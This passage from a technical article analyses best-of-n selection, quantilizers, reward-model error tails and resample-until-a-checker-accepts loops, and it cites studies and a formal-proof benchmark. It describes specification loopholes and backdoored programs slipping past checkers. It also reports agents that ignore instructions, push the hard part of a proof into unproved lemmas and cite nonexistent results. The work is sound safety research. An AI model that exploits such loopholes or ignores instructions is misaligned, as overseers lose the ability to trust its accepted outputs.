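The worthless answer has a hidden cost of about 1, the gap between its score quantile and its value, so the average hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.001. The bound limits the expected hidden cost of best-of-n to 0.001·n. At n = 1,000, the limit is 1 and the actual expected cost is 0.63. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the mean score quantile rises by less than 0.01, while the expected hidden cost rises by more than 0.5.

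The bound also predicts where the peak will be. Subtracting the largest permitted cost from the mean score quantile gives a guaranteed value of n/(n+1) − 0.001·n, which is highest at n = 31. At that point, one more draw adds about as much to the mean score quantile (1/n²) as to the expected cost (0.001). If a fraction δ of candidates is worthless and ranks at the top, the best n is therefore about 1/√δ. Such a fault stays hidden until n is around 1/δ, so an operator who keeps raising n until the decline is unmistakable will reach about thirty times the best n in this example.

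The quantilizer peaks a little higher than best-of-n, at 0.955 near n = 22, but does worse at large n because worthless answers make up more and more of the fraction it keeps.

No softer form of selection could beat 0.955 here. Any rule whose density ratio never falls as the score rises is equivalent to choosing q at random from some distribution and then running a q-quantilizer, so its expected value is an average over quantilizers and cannot exceed the value of the best one. Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson are all rules of this kind. Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws, peaks at 0.94, the same as ordinary best-of-n to two decimal places, with about 31 draws on average. Tuning the strength of selection can therefore prevent most of the loss, but preventing more requires information the score does not contain.

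In this example, best-of-n drops back to the base level at about n = 690, far sooner than on a curve of Gao's form with the same peak. The fall is steep because every prompt has its cliff at the same place. We would expect a gentler decline if faults appeared at different depths in the ranking for different prompts.

### Where the curve can turn

Gui and colleagues treat the general case with one function. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of candidates at score quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

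V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

and the effect of one more draw is

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The second formula holds because another draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, in which case true reward changes by the difference in Q between the two. The weight u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the first n candidates all fall below quantile u and the new one lands above it. This weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the value of the 101st draw depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near quantile 0.99.

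Best-of-n can therefore get worse as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, and Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never changes direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, an operator can stop at the first n where another draw doesn't help, because no larger n will do better.

Khalaf and colleagues had earlier proved a related theorem for a wider family of selection rules, including Best-of-Poisson. They concluded that as selection strengthens, expected true reward either moves in only one direction or turns exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise, the last of which they call reward grokking.

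The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward equals the score quantile up to 0.99, is zero from there to 0.9999, and is 1 above that. Expected true reward under best-of-n then climbs to 0.81 at n = 10, falls to 0.05 near n = 460 and exceeds 0.99 by n = 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds when Q changes direction at most once. Many reward models may meet this condition, but an operator has to check it, and a few hundred draws per prompt provide almost no information about the top 0.01 per cent of the ranking.

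### How the tail of the error matters

Random noise in the proxy score does not by itself make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues note that if the score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in score. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the combined variance of reward and noise, so with equal variances true reward rises half as much as the score. They attributed the decline in their experiments mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long ones.

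*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors that are not Gaussian. It considers a rule that returns a random answer from those scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

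The reason is how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Under a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is much more likely to combine good quality with a moderate error than to get its whole score from error. Under a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which has exponential tails, the larger error is only 2.7 times rarer, and the ratio is the same for any two positive errors that differ by 1. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99. The table assumes that quality itself follows a standard normal distribution.

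| Error added to quality | Average quality of answers scoring 10 | Average quality of answers scoring 100 | Best-of-n as n grows, if quality has upper and lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 5 | 50 | Approaches the best possible quality |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 1 | Levels off above the base average |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.4 | 0.04 | Rises, then returns to the base average |

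The last column gives the three regimes that Gui and colleagues derive for bounded true reward and independent error. In 54 simulated settings with up to 512 draws, true reward clearly declined with every Student t error with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but not with any Gaussian or Laplace error. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A rising curve is therefore not evidence about n beyond the tested range.

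If the error is heavy-tailed but independent of quality, best-of-n may gain nothing in the limit, but the returned answer is still as good as a base draw. Best-of-n can become worse than no selection only if the error depends on quality. An example adapted from Kwa and colleagues shows that such dependence can defeat selection even when the error is Gaussian wherever it occurs and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality again follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly. A Gaussian error of 8 or more occurs about three times in 100,000, while a quality of 8 or more occurs less than once in 10^15 draws. Nearly every answer with a very high score therefore has a quality within one standard deviation of the average, and average quality can't rise above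 1.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded rewards. If the error is Gaussian and its variance depends on quality, the quality of the answer best-of-n selects approaches the level with the noisiest scores as n grows, even if that level is the worst. They simulated the case where the worst answers have the noisiest scores, using six strengths of correlation between score and quality. Quality had clearly declined by n = 512 in four of the six settings, and in one of them it fell below the base average. In one of the four settings with a decline, the score still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

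### What tests of real reward models found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the other scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also ran a search algorithm to find text with very high Starling scores. The best sequence it found scored only about 2 points above the average, and Llama would produce it with probability about e^−1340, so best-of-n would never draw such a sequence in practice.

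If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't easily explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Gui and colleagues compared reward-model scores with verified correctness. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to n = 256 under any of them. When they received only the answer, there was a statistically clear decline under one, Tulu-3 8B. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at n = 256 (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers it scored in the top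 one per cent went from 5.4 points above average correctness to 3.1 points below.

Further tests count against the obvious explanation for the failure, that a reward model cannot judge an answer without its question. When the researchers kept the chat format and masked the question, the peak moved back up to n = 96, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance. When they shuffled the question, the peak came at n = 16, again with no clear drop. The answer-only condition had also changed the chat template, which may have caused some or all of the failure. Results with the Skywork Qwen3-4B reward model kept improving up to n = 256 even without the question.

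Their broadest test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. They paired 13 reward models with five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top eighth of the ranking was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

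| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

For three of these four models, selection did harm as soon as there were two draws. Size did not prevent this, since the 340-billion-parameter model failed too. Starling belongs to the same family as the model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed, so light-tailed scores are little assurance that selection is safe. Gui and colleagues confirmed this across the collection, where a measure of how far the top scores spread out did worse than guessing at identifying the pairings that needed a lower n.

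Failure looks less common in these results than in Gao's experiments, but the two tests drew very different numbers of answers per prompt. With 32 answers per prompt, the PPE test could not detect a fault confined to the top one per cent, and the worthless answer in the invented example would have lowered the result by about three points. The low failure rate supports using small values of n on tasks like these, but it is weak evidence about n = 1,000.

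### Choosing n from labelled answers

Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, an algorithm to find the strength of selection at which expected true reward peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. For best-of-n, differentiating the density n·u^(n−1) with respect to n gives the slope of expected true reward, which is the average, over returned answers, of true reward times (1/n + ln u). Since 1/n + ln u averages zero over those answers, the slope equals the covariance between true reward and ln u. At the peak this covariance is zero, so among the returned answers, a higher rank no longer goes with higher true reward.

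The same method sets the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-n, it holds n fixed and tunes the temperature. If no temperature reaches the peak, as can happen when n is small, it returns the best value available.

Gui and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the PPE collection. For each pairing of task and reward model, they used half the data to check whether the four highest-ranked of the 32 answers were worse than average. If so, the rule capped n at the value that had worked best in that half. Otherwise it left n at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Over all 65 pairings, the cap raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points compared with using n = 32. On the six pairings whose top eighth was worse than average, it gained 9.2 points. A rank-based version of soft best-of-n, applied to every pairing, gained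 0.7 points overall and 9.2 on those six, so the cap's advantage was too small to be convincing. Ordinary rank accuracy was also about as good as the new measure at predicting where a cap would help.

The cap is still more informative, because it shows which task and reward model are at fault. Soft selection by rank also has an advantage over soft selection by raw score, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not their size. If the worthless answer in the invented example scored 100 instead of 1, soft best-of-n at any moderate temperature would return it almost every time it was drawn, while a rank-based rule would behave as before. Gui and colleagues also mention Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method that estimates the shape of the score's tail and selects more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. It needs no labelled answers, but they could not compare it with their cap because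 the public data lacked the necessary inputs.

Tuning n to labels protects only against harms the labels measure. A test suite can show that best-of-32 returns more broken programs than best-of-2, but it gives no information about a security hole that no test covers. For such a harm, the operator has only the worst-case guarantee that best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely as a single draw does. Lowering the cap on n lowers this bound for every harm.

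### Separating the number of draws from the strength of selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied the limits of any method when the reward model has a known average error. This error, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy score and true reward over base draws. *Coverage*, C, is the average density ratio of some ideal rule over its own outputs, and it is small when the base distribution often produces good answers. They prove that no method can guarantee coming closer than about √(C·ε²) to the ideal rule's true reward.

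Best-of-n has two sources of loss in this analysis. The first shrinks roughly as C/n and reflects the chance that the batch contains no good answer. The second, √(n·ε²), comes from the same cap on the density ratio as the harm bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error after selection is at most ε times the square root of the average density ratio, and for best-of-n the density ratio never exceeds n.

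The squared-error bound covers errors in either direction, unlike the harm bound. Carey's counterexamples relied on large hidden benefits cancelling large hidden harms in the average, and squared errors cannot cancel. The squared-error bound is also tighter when errors are small and widespread. If every score is too high by 0.01, the harm bound at n = 30 allows a loss of 0.3, while the squared-error bound allows 0.055. The harm bound is tighter when errors are rare and large. In the example of the worthless answer, ε² is about 0.001, so at n = 31 the squared-error bound allows a loss of 0.18, while the harm bound allows 0.031.

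With the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n is around (C·ε²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n cannot in general improve on this dependence on ε. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.03 for the best possible method. Best-of-n falls short because raising n makes it more likely to find a good answer but also increases the damage from reward-model errors. When the ideal rule's *largest* density ratio is small, a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly as good as any other method.

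Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. Each answer gets a target density ratio of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The operator chooses β, and the algorithm estimates λ from a first batch of draws so that the target probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each candidate with probability proportional to its density ratio (target to base), and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more base draw. Answers scoring below λ are never accepted, and above λ the density ratio rises linearly with the score, up to (highest possible score − λ)/β. More draws bring the output closer to the target without raising this maximum ratio, much as drawing more candidates and choosing at random from the top group brings best-of-n closer to a quantilizer.

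The target distribution maximizes the expected score minus β times the *χ²-divergence*, which is half the amount by which the average density ratio exceeds one. χ²-divergence restricts rare catastrophes much more tightly than KL divergence does because it averages the ratio itself, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. If the average density ratio is at most C, an event with base probability p has probability at most √(C·p) after selection. For p = 10^-20 and C = 100, this bound is one in a billion.

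In the example of the worthless answer, with scores equal to score quantiles, the best setting is β = 0.003. It gives an expected value of 0.949, which is between the peaks of best-of-n and the exact quantilizer, and further draws do not change it. Huang and colleagues prove a general form of this stability, which they call scaling-monotonicity. True reward may still fall as draws increase, but never below a lower bound that depends on β. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n improved and then got worse, while their method did not get worse. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which an operator seldom knows.

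### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism never gives a higher-scoring answer a lower density ratio, so the ceiling of 0.955 in the example applies to it too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argued that it holds back every unusual answer alike, including the genuinely better ones. Their method, *caution*, also uses an estimate of how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model.

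One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the base model. Its predictions should be accurate on answers like those and poor on strange ones. To choose among n candidates, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each proxy score and returns the candidate with the highest result. The training needs prompts but no human labels, and each candidate takes about as much extra compute as scoring it a second time. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

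The researchers tested caution on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then applied it to GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Accuracy: peak, then at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
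| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by 3.3 points and cut the later loss from nearly 8 points to 1.5. On the two benchmarks outside the predictor's training data, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked better than using both signals (bottom row). The reward model was evidently inaccurate on those tasks, and much of caution's benefit there may have come from giving it less weight. Gui and colleagues had found no clear decline on GSM8K up to n = 256 with four other reward models, so the size of the loss that caution reduces varies a good deal from one reward model to another.

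Penalizing unfamiliar answers as a form of caution can beat the 0.955 ceiling if worthless answers look unfamiliar, because the penalty can then push them below ordinary good ones. Ideally, it would rule them out, and the value of best-of-n would keep rising with n. But the worst-case factor is still n, and a harmful answer that looks ordinary receives almost no penalty.

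## Resampling until a checker accepts

Some tasks come with a *checker*, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a formal verifier, which accepts or rejects a candidate instead of scoring it as a reward model does. A system can then keep generating plans, programs or proofs until one passes. The number of draws is not fixed in advance, so the strength of selection isn't either.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's environment behaves, a *safety specification* states a property the system must have, and a *verifier* provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. An operator could apply the same three parts to plans from an untrusted AI and act only on plans that the verifier passes. The operator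 may then be tempted to resample until a plan passes, because a rejected plan wastes only computation.

### Retrying as conditioning

Let q be the *pass rate*, the probability that a single draw from the base distribution p passes the checker. The loop returns an acceptable candidate x on the first draw with probability p(x). It returns x on the second draw with probability (1 − q)·p(x), because the first draw must have failed, and so on. Adding these up gives

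Q(x) = p(x) · (1 + (1−q) + (1−q)² + …) = p(x)/q

Rejected candidates have probability zero, so the output follows the base distribution conditioned on passing. This is an exact q-quantilizer, where q is the probability that a base sample passes. If passing candidates score 1 and all others score 0, the passing ones make up the top fraction q, and each is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor's bound therefore applies in full.

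The operator of Taylor's quantilizer chooses q, but in a retry loop the difficulty of the task determines it. The same model with the same checker has a density ratio of 10 on a task where one candidate in ten passes, and 10,000 on a task where one in 10,000 passes. Suppose that on both tasks, one candidate in a million is a working program with a backdoor that the checker doesn't test for. Then one accepted program in 100,000 has the backdoor on the easy task, compared with one in 100 on the hard task.

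The average number of draws needed for an acceptance is also 1/q, so the operator can estimate the density ratio from the number of draws. A single run gives only a rough estimate, but an answer that took 8,000 draws warrants much more scrutiny than one that took two.

Most loops give up after some number of attempts K. The chance of releasing a particular acceptable candidate is then

p(x) · (1 − (1−q)^K) / q

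which is never more than K·p(x). The cap therefore gives the operator a limit to choose, much like n in best-of-n. But this limit counts the runs that end without an answer. Among runs that do release something, the density ratio is still 1/q, and that is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer.

### How difficulty changes the share of wrong answers

A *false accept* is a candidate that passes the checker although it is wrong or harmful. Let r be the share of candidates that are right, and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. If the checker accepts every right candidate, the pass rate is r + (1−r)·f, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

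(1−r)·f / (r + (1−r)·f)

The table uses a checker that passes only one wrong candidate in 1,000.

| Candidates that are right | Pass rate | Density ratio of accepted answers | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 909 | 91% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but harder tasks have many more wrong candidates for each right one. Most accepted answers are wrong once right candidates are rarer than about one in 1,000, which is the checker's false-accept rate. The harm bound holds in every row and is exact here. In the bottom row, false accepts make up just under 0.1 per cent of base draws, and multiplying by 909 gives 91 per cent of accepted answers.

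A stricter checker removes the errors it tests for, but it can make other harms more common among accepted answers. If the false-accept rate in the bottom row fell to zero, the pass rate would fall to 0.01 per cent and the density ratio would rise from 909 to 10,000. The backdoor would appear in one per cent of accepted programs instead of 0.09 per cent. The chance of releasing it within 100 attempts would stay just under one in 10,000, because the stricter loop more often ends without an answer.

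Weak checkers help surprisingly little. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a programming experiment with artificial checkers built to reject about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs. If ten per cent of all programs are right, the formula predicts that 13, 18 and 31 per cent of accepted programs will be right, respectively. For 99 per cent to be right, the checker would have to reject about 99.9 per cent of wrong programs.

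### What a larger retry budget changes

When draws on a single task are independent, earlier rejections don't affect which candidate passes next. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore the same for every budget, but a larger budget raises the chance of releasing a wrong answer. The figures below are for the task in which 0.01 per cent of candidates are right.

| Attempts allowed | No answer | Right answer released | Wrong answer released | Released answers that are wrong |
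|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 6% | 61% | 91% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 9% | 91% | 91% |

Over a mixture of tasks, the share of released answers that are wrong does rise with the number of attempts allowed. Suppose half the tasks are like this one, and in the other half ten per cent of candidates are right. With one attempt per task, 1.9 per cent of released answers are wrong. This rises to 9 per cent with up to 100 attempts, 37 per cent with up to 1,000 and 46 per cent with no limit. The loop finishes the easy tasks early, so nearly all the later attempts go to hard tasks, where most acceptances are false.

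### Unit tests as checkers

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws", Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured these effects on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a small original set of unit tests and an extended version, HumanEval+ or MBPP+, with many more. They used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as right only if it also passed the extended tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama and Cohere Command families.

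Weaker models had a higher share of false accepts among their passing programs, and this share fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. False accepts limit how much retrying can help. If 80 per cent of a weak model's passing programs are right, it cannot match a strong model that is right 85 per cent of the time on its first attempt, however often it retries. Several of the models tested could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests.

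Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results with a penalty for false accepts. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the setting, and a run with no passing program scored zero. With no penalty for computation, they reordered the 200 programs for each task 1,000 times and averaged the score for each number of attempts up to 200. When a false accept lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts scored best.

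When attempts are free and independent, the best budget for a single task is either unlimited or zero, because each acceptance has the same expected value however late it comes. If that value is positive, the loop should run until a candidate passes, and otherwise it should not start. With a 4-point penalty for accepting a wrong candidate and the one-in-1,000 checker, retrying is worthwhile only if more than about 0.4 per cent of candidates are right. The best budget can fall between these extremes when an operator has a mixture of tasks and cannot tell them apart. In the half-easy, half-hard mixture, the best budget is about 30 attempts per task, and an unlimited budget loses 1.3 points per task on average.

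The experiment showed the same mechanism. Task difficulty was strongly bimodal, and the share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts as the easy tasks dropped out. The rise ranged from steep for Llama-3.1-70B to gradual for Code Llama and Command, and the researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference. The falsely accepted code was also worse in other ways, such as ignoring naming conventions the prompt asked for.

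These models are now old, and better ones produce more correct candidates on such simple tasks. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model on tasks hard enough that correct candidates are rare. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a general version, where a sampling method's loss depends on how well the generator covers good answers and on the verifier's errors.

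Adding a second checker helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the hardest task above, a second checker that independently passes one wrong candidate in 1,000 would cut the share of accepted candidates that are wrong from 91 per cent to 1 per cent. If a tenth of the wrong candidates that pass the first checker also pass the second, that share is still 50 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes such correlations in a method for dividing computation between sampling and checking. It models correlation between generators and errors that recur when the same verifier runs again. It tests the method on public runs of coding agents and the results of 175 submissions to SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks.

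### What a proof checker cannot rule out

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a compiler checks every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers like Lean's as *oracle* verifiers, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. The false-accept rate for proof errors is therefore zero, so no accepted proof contains such errors, no matter how hard the theorem is or how many attempts it took.

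The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its writer meant. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly accept a proof that it does. This is a false accept relative to what the writer meant, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If one per cent of candidates use the loophole and 0.01 per cent do the intended job, 99 per cent of accepted answers use the loophole. Retrying makes this problem worse on hard tasks, because a loophole is usually much easier to find than a real solution.

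Researchers have found such gaps in both machine-written and human-written specifications. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications to test whether language models can write programs with proofs of correctness. They manually inspected a random sample of the translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions, some because machine translation between languages had dropped conditions and others because the human author had left them out. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification for a program that swaps upper and lower case. The specification allowed any capital letter as the result for a lower-case input, and any result for other inputs. The verifier accepted it, and would also have accepted a specification with no requirements.

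*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program refers to the intended specification, and whether that specification captures the intended meaning. Automatically checking that the program refers to the specification is not enough, because a named specification that is always true can pass this check.

The largest set of graded examples comes from open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's online catalogue listed as open. The agent checked its own arguments in ordinary language, without formal proof, and returned 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them.

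| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

A sound proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments. If the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, it would have accepted the other 63, and 50 of those (79 per cent) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Some misreadings came from unstated conventions, others from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Problem 75, for example, was an accurate copy of a flawed statement he had published. Of the 13 solutions to the intended questions, nine were already in the literature.

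The same difficulty persists when the proofs are formal. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, using Lean to check its proofs, and obtained proofs of nine. For two of the problems, the agent found valid proofs under one meaning of "density" before the researchers amended the statements to specify another. The agent also solved a problem from a list by Ben Green for real-valued functions, before Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

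After each of the nine solutions, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. But a later review by Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements covered seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Some statements were variants or parts of a larger problem, so a valid proof could leave the main question open.

Safeguards that take less effort can catch some bad statements before the search begins. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave an agent 492 conjectures about integer sequences that a language model had translated into Lean. They required the agent to prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms. This check exposes a definition of the wrong sequence, but it misses errors in what the conjecture claims about the sequence. The team still reviewed the results by hand before counting 44 conjectures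 as proved.

In the guaranteed-safe setting, the world model is another source of false accepts. A plan that violates the specification in reality can satisfy it in the model if the model omits one of the plan's effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and is conservative where feasible. The harder it is to find a plan that is actually safe and effective, the larger the share of accepted plans that will pass only because of effects the model still omits.

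### Feedback between attempts

The formulas so far assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the base distribution. In many loops, the model instead revises its last attempt using the checker's error messages. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five rounds of revision on most tasks, and the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues could run for up to 3,000 episodes, each with many exchanges with Lean.

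Feedback makes the search more efficient but weakens the harm guarantee. If every attempt is harmful with probability at most ε, whatever feedback came before it, then the probability of releasing something harmful in K attempts is at most K·ε. Trusting the first drafts a model writes without feedback isn't enough to establish that condition, because a model that has seen forty rejections may start to write things it would almost never write at first. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't limit how much more likely those things become.

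In failed runs of the Lean experiment, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a supporting lemma that restated the theorem, then left the lemma unproved. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other runs it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean rejects unproved lemmas, so neither habit led to a false accept, but a less strict checker might have accepted such proofs. As a related precaution, Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from the models, which could otherwise have written programs to fit the tests.

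An operator can restore independence by starting each run afresh and treating a complete run, with all its internal feedback, as one raw draw. The base distribution is then the distribution of outputs from complete runs, and the operator has to trust that distribution.

### The FrontierMath Erdős runs

Retrying is most attractive when right answers are rare, valuable and easy to check reliably. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested retrying under nearly ideal conditions. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one run per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to produce a Lean proof or disproof.

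The checker, Comparator, is designed to withstand deliberate cheating. It compares the submitted theorem and every definition the theorem depends on with trusted copies, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof in a separate environment. A model therefore gains nothing by altering the theorem statement or switching off Lean's checks on its own machine.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then ran Astra again several times, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought its total to five.

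| Erdős problem | Result | Successful runs | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem that had remained open. A single run could easily have missed it, along with Problems 548 and 571, which is a strong reason to try again. But all the runs together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

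The failures are just as relevant to the case for retries. Astra completed 172 unsuccessful runs on 56 other conjectures, and the checker accepted none of them. A weaker checker that passed one failed run in 100 would have had an 82 per cent chance of accepting at least one false solution to a well-known problem. With a sound checker, the failures cost money but did not put a false proof into circulation.

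Selection among complete runs was also mild. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so conditioning on success changed little on those problems, and even one success in three implies a density ratio of only about 3. These estimates are rough because there were very few runs, and the set-ups varied, so the runs were not draws from a single distribution. The pass rate for the unsolved conjectures is unknown. Three failures in a row are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a success rate as high as 63 per cent.

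The results still depend on the formal statements. Fifty came from an existing public library, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test, acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that errors might remain and said it was seeking further expert review. It also expected Lean itself to contain bugs, but thought false accepts from them would be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognize. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

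## Selecting at every step of a long task

In the FrontierMath Erdős runs, each complete attempt at a conjecture was one raw draw, no matter how many steps the model took. Many agents instead draw several candidates for each step, carry out the highest-scoring one, and observe the result before drawing candidates for the next. The n-fold limit on harm then holds for each step, but not for the task as a whole.

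### Why the factors multiply

The base probability of a k-step plan is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Best-of-n at every step can multiply each of these k factors by up to n, so the whole plan can become up to n^k times more likely. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest such ratio, so each step can add up to ln n, for a total of up to k·ln n.

Suppose an agent causes serious damage only if it takes a particular shortcut at each of ten steps. A base draw takes each shortcut with probability one per cent, so the damage has a base rate of 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Suppose also that the proxy score ranks the shortcut highest at every step because it looks like fast progress. Best-of-100 then takes the shortcut whenever it appears among the hundred candidates, and the probability that it appears at a given step is 63.4 per cent. Over ten steps, the probability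 of damage is 0.634^10, or about one per cent.

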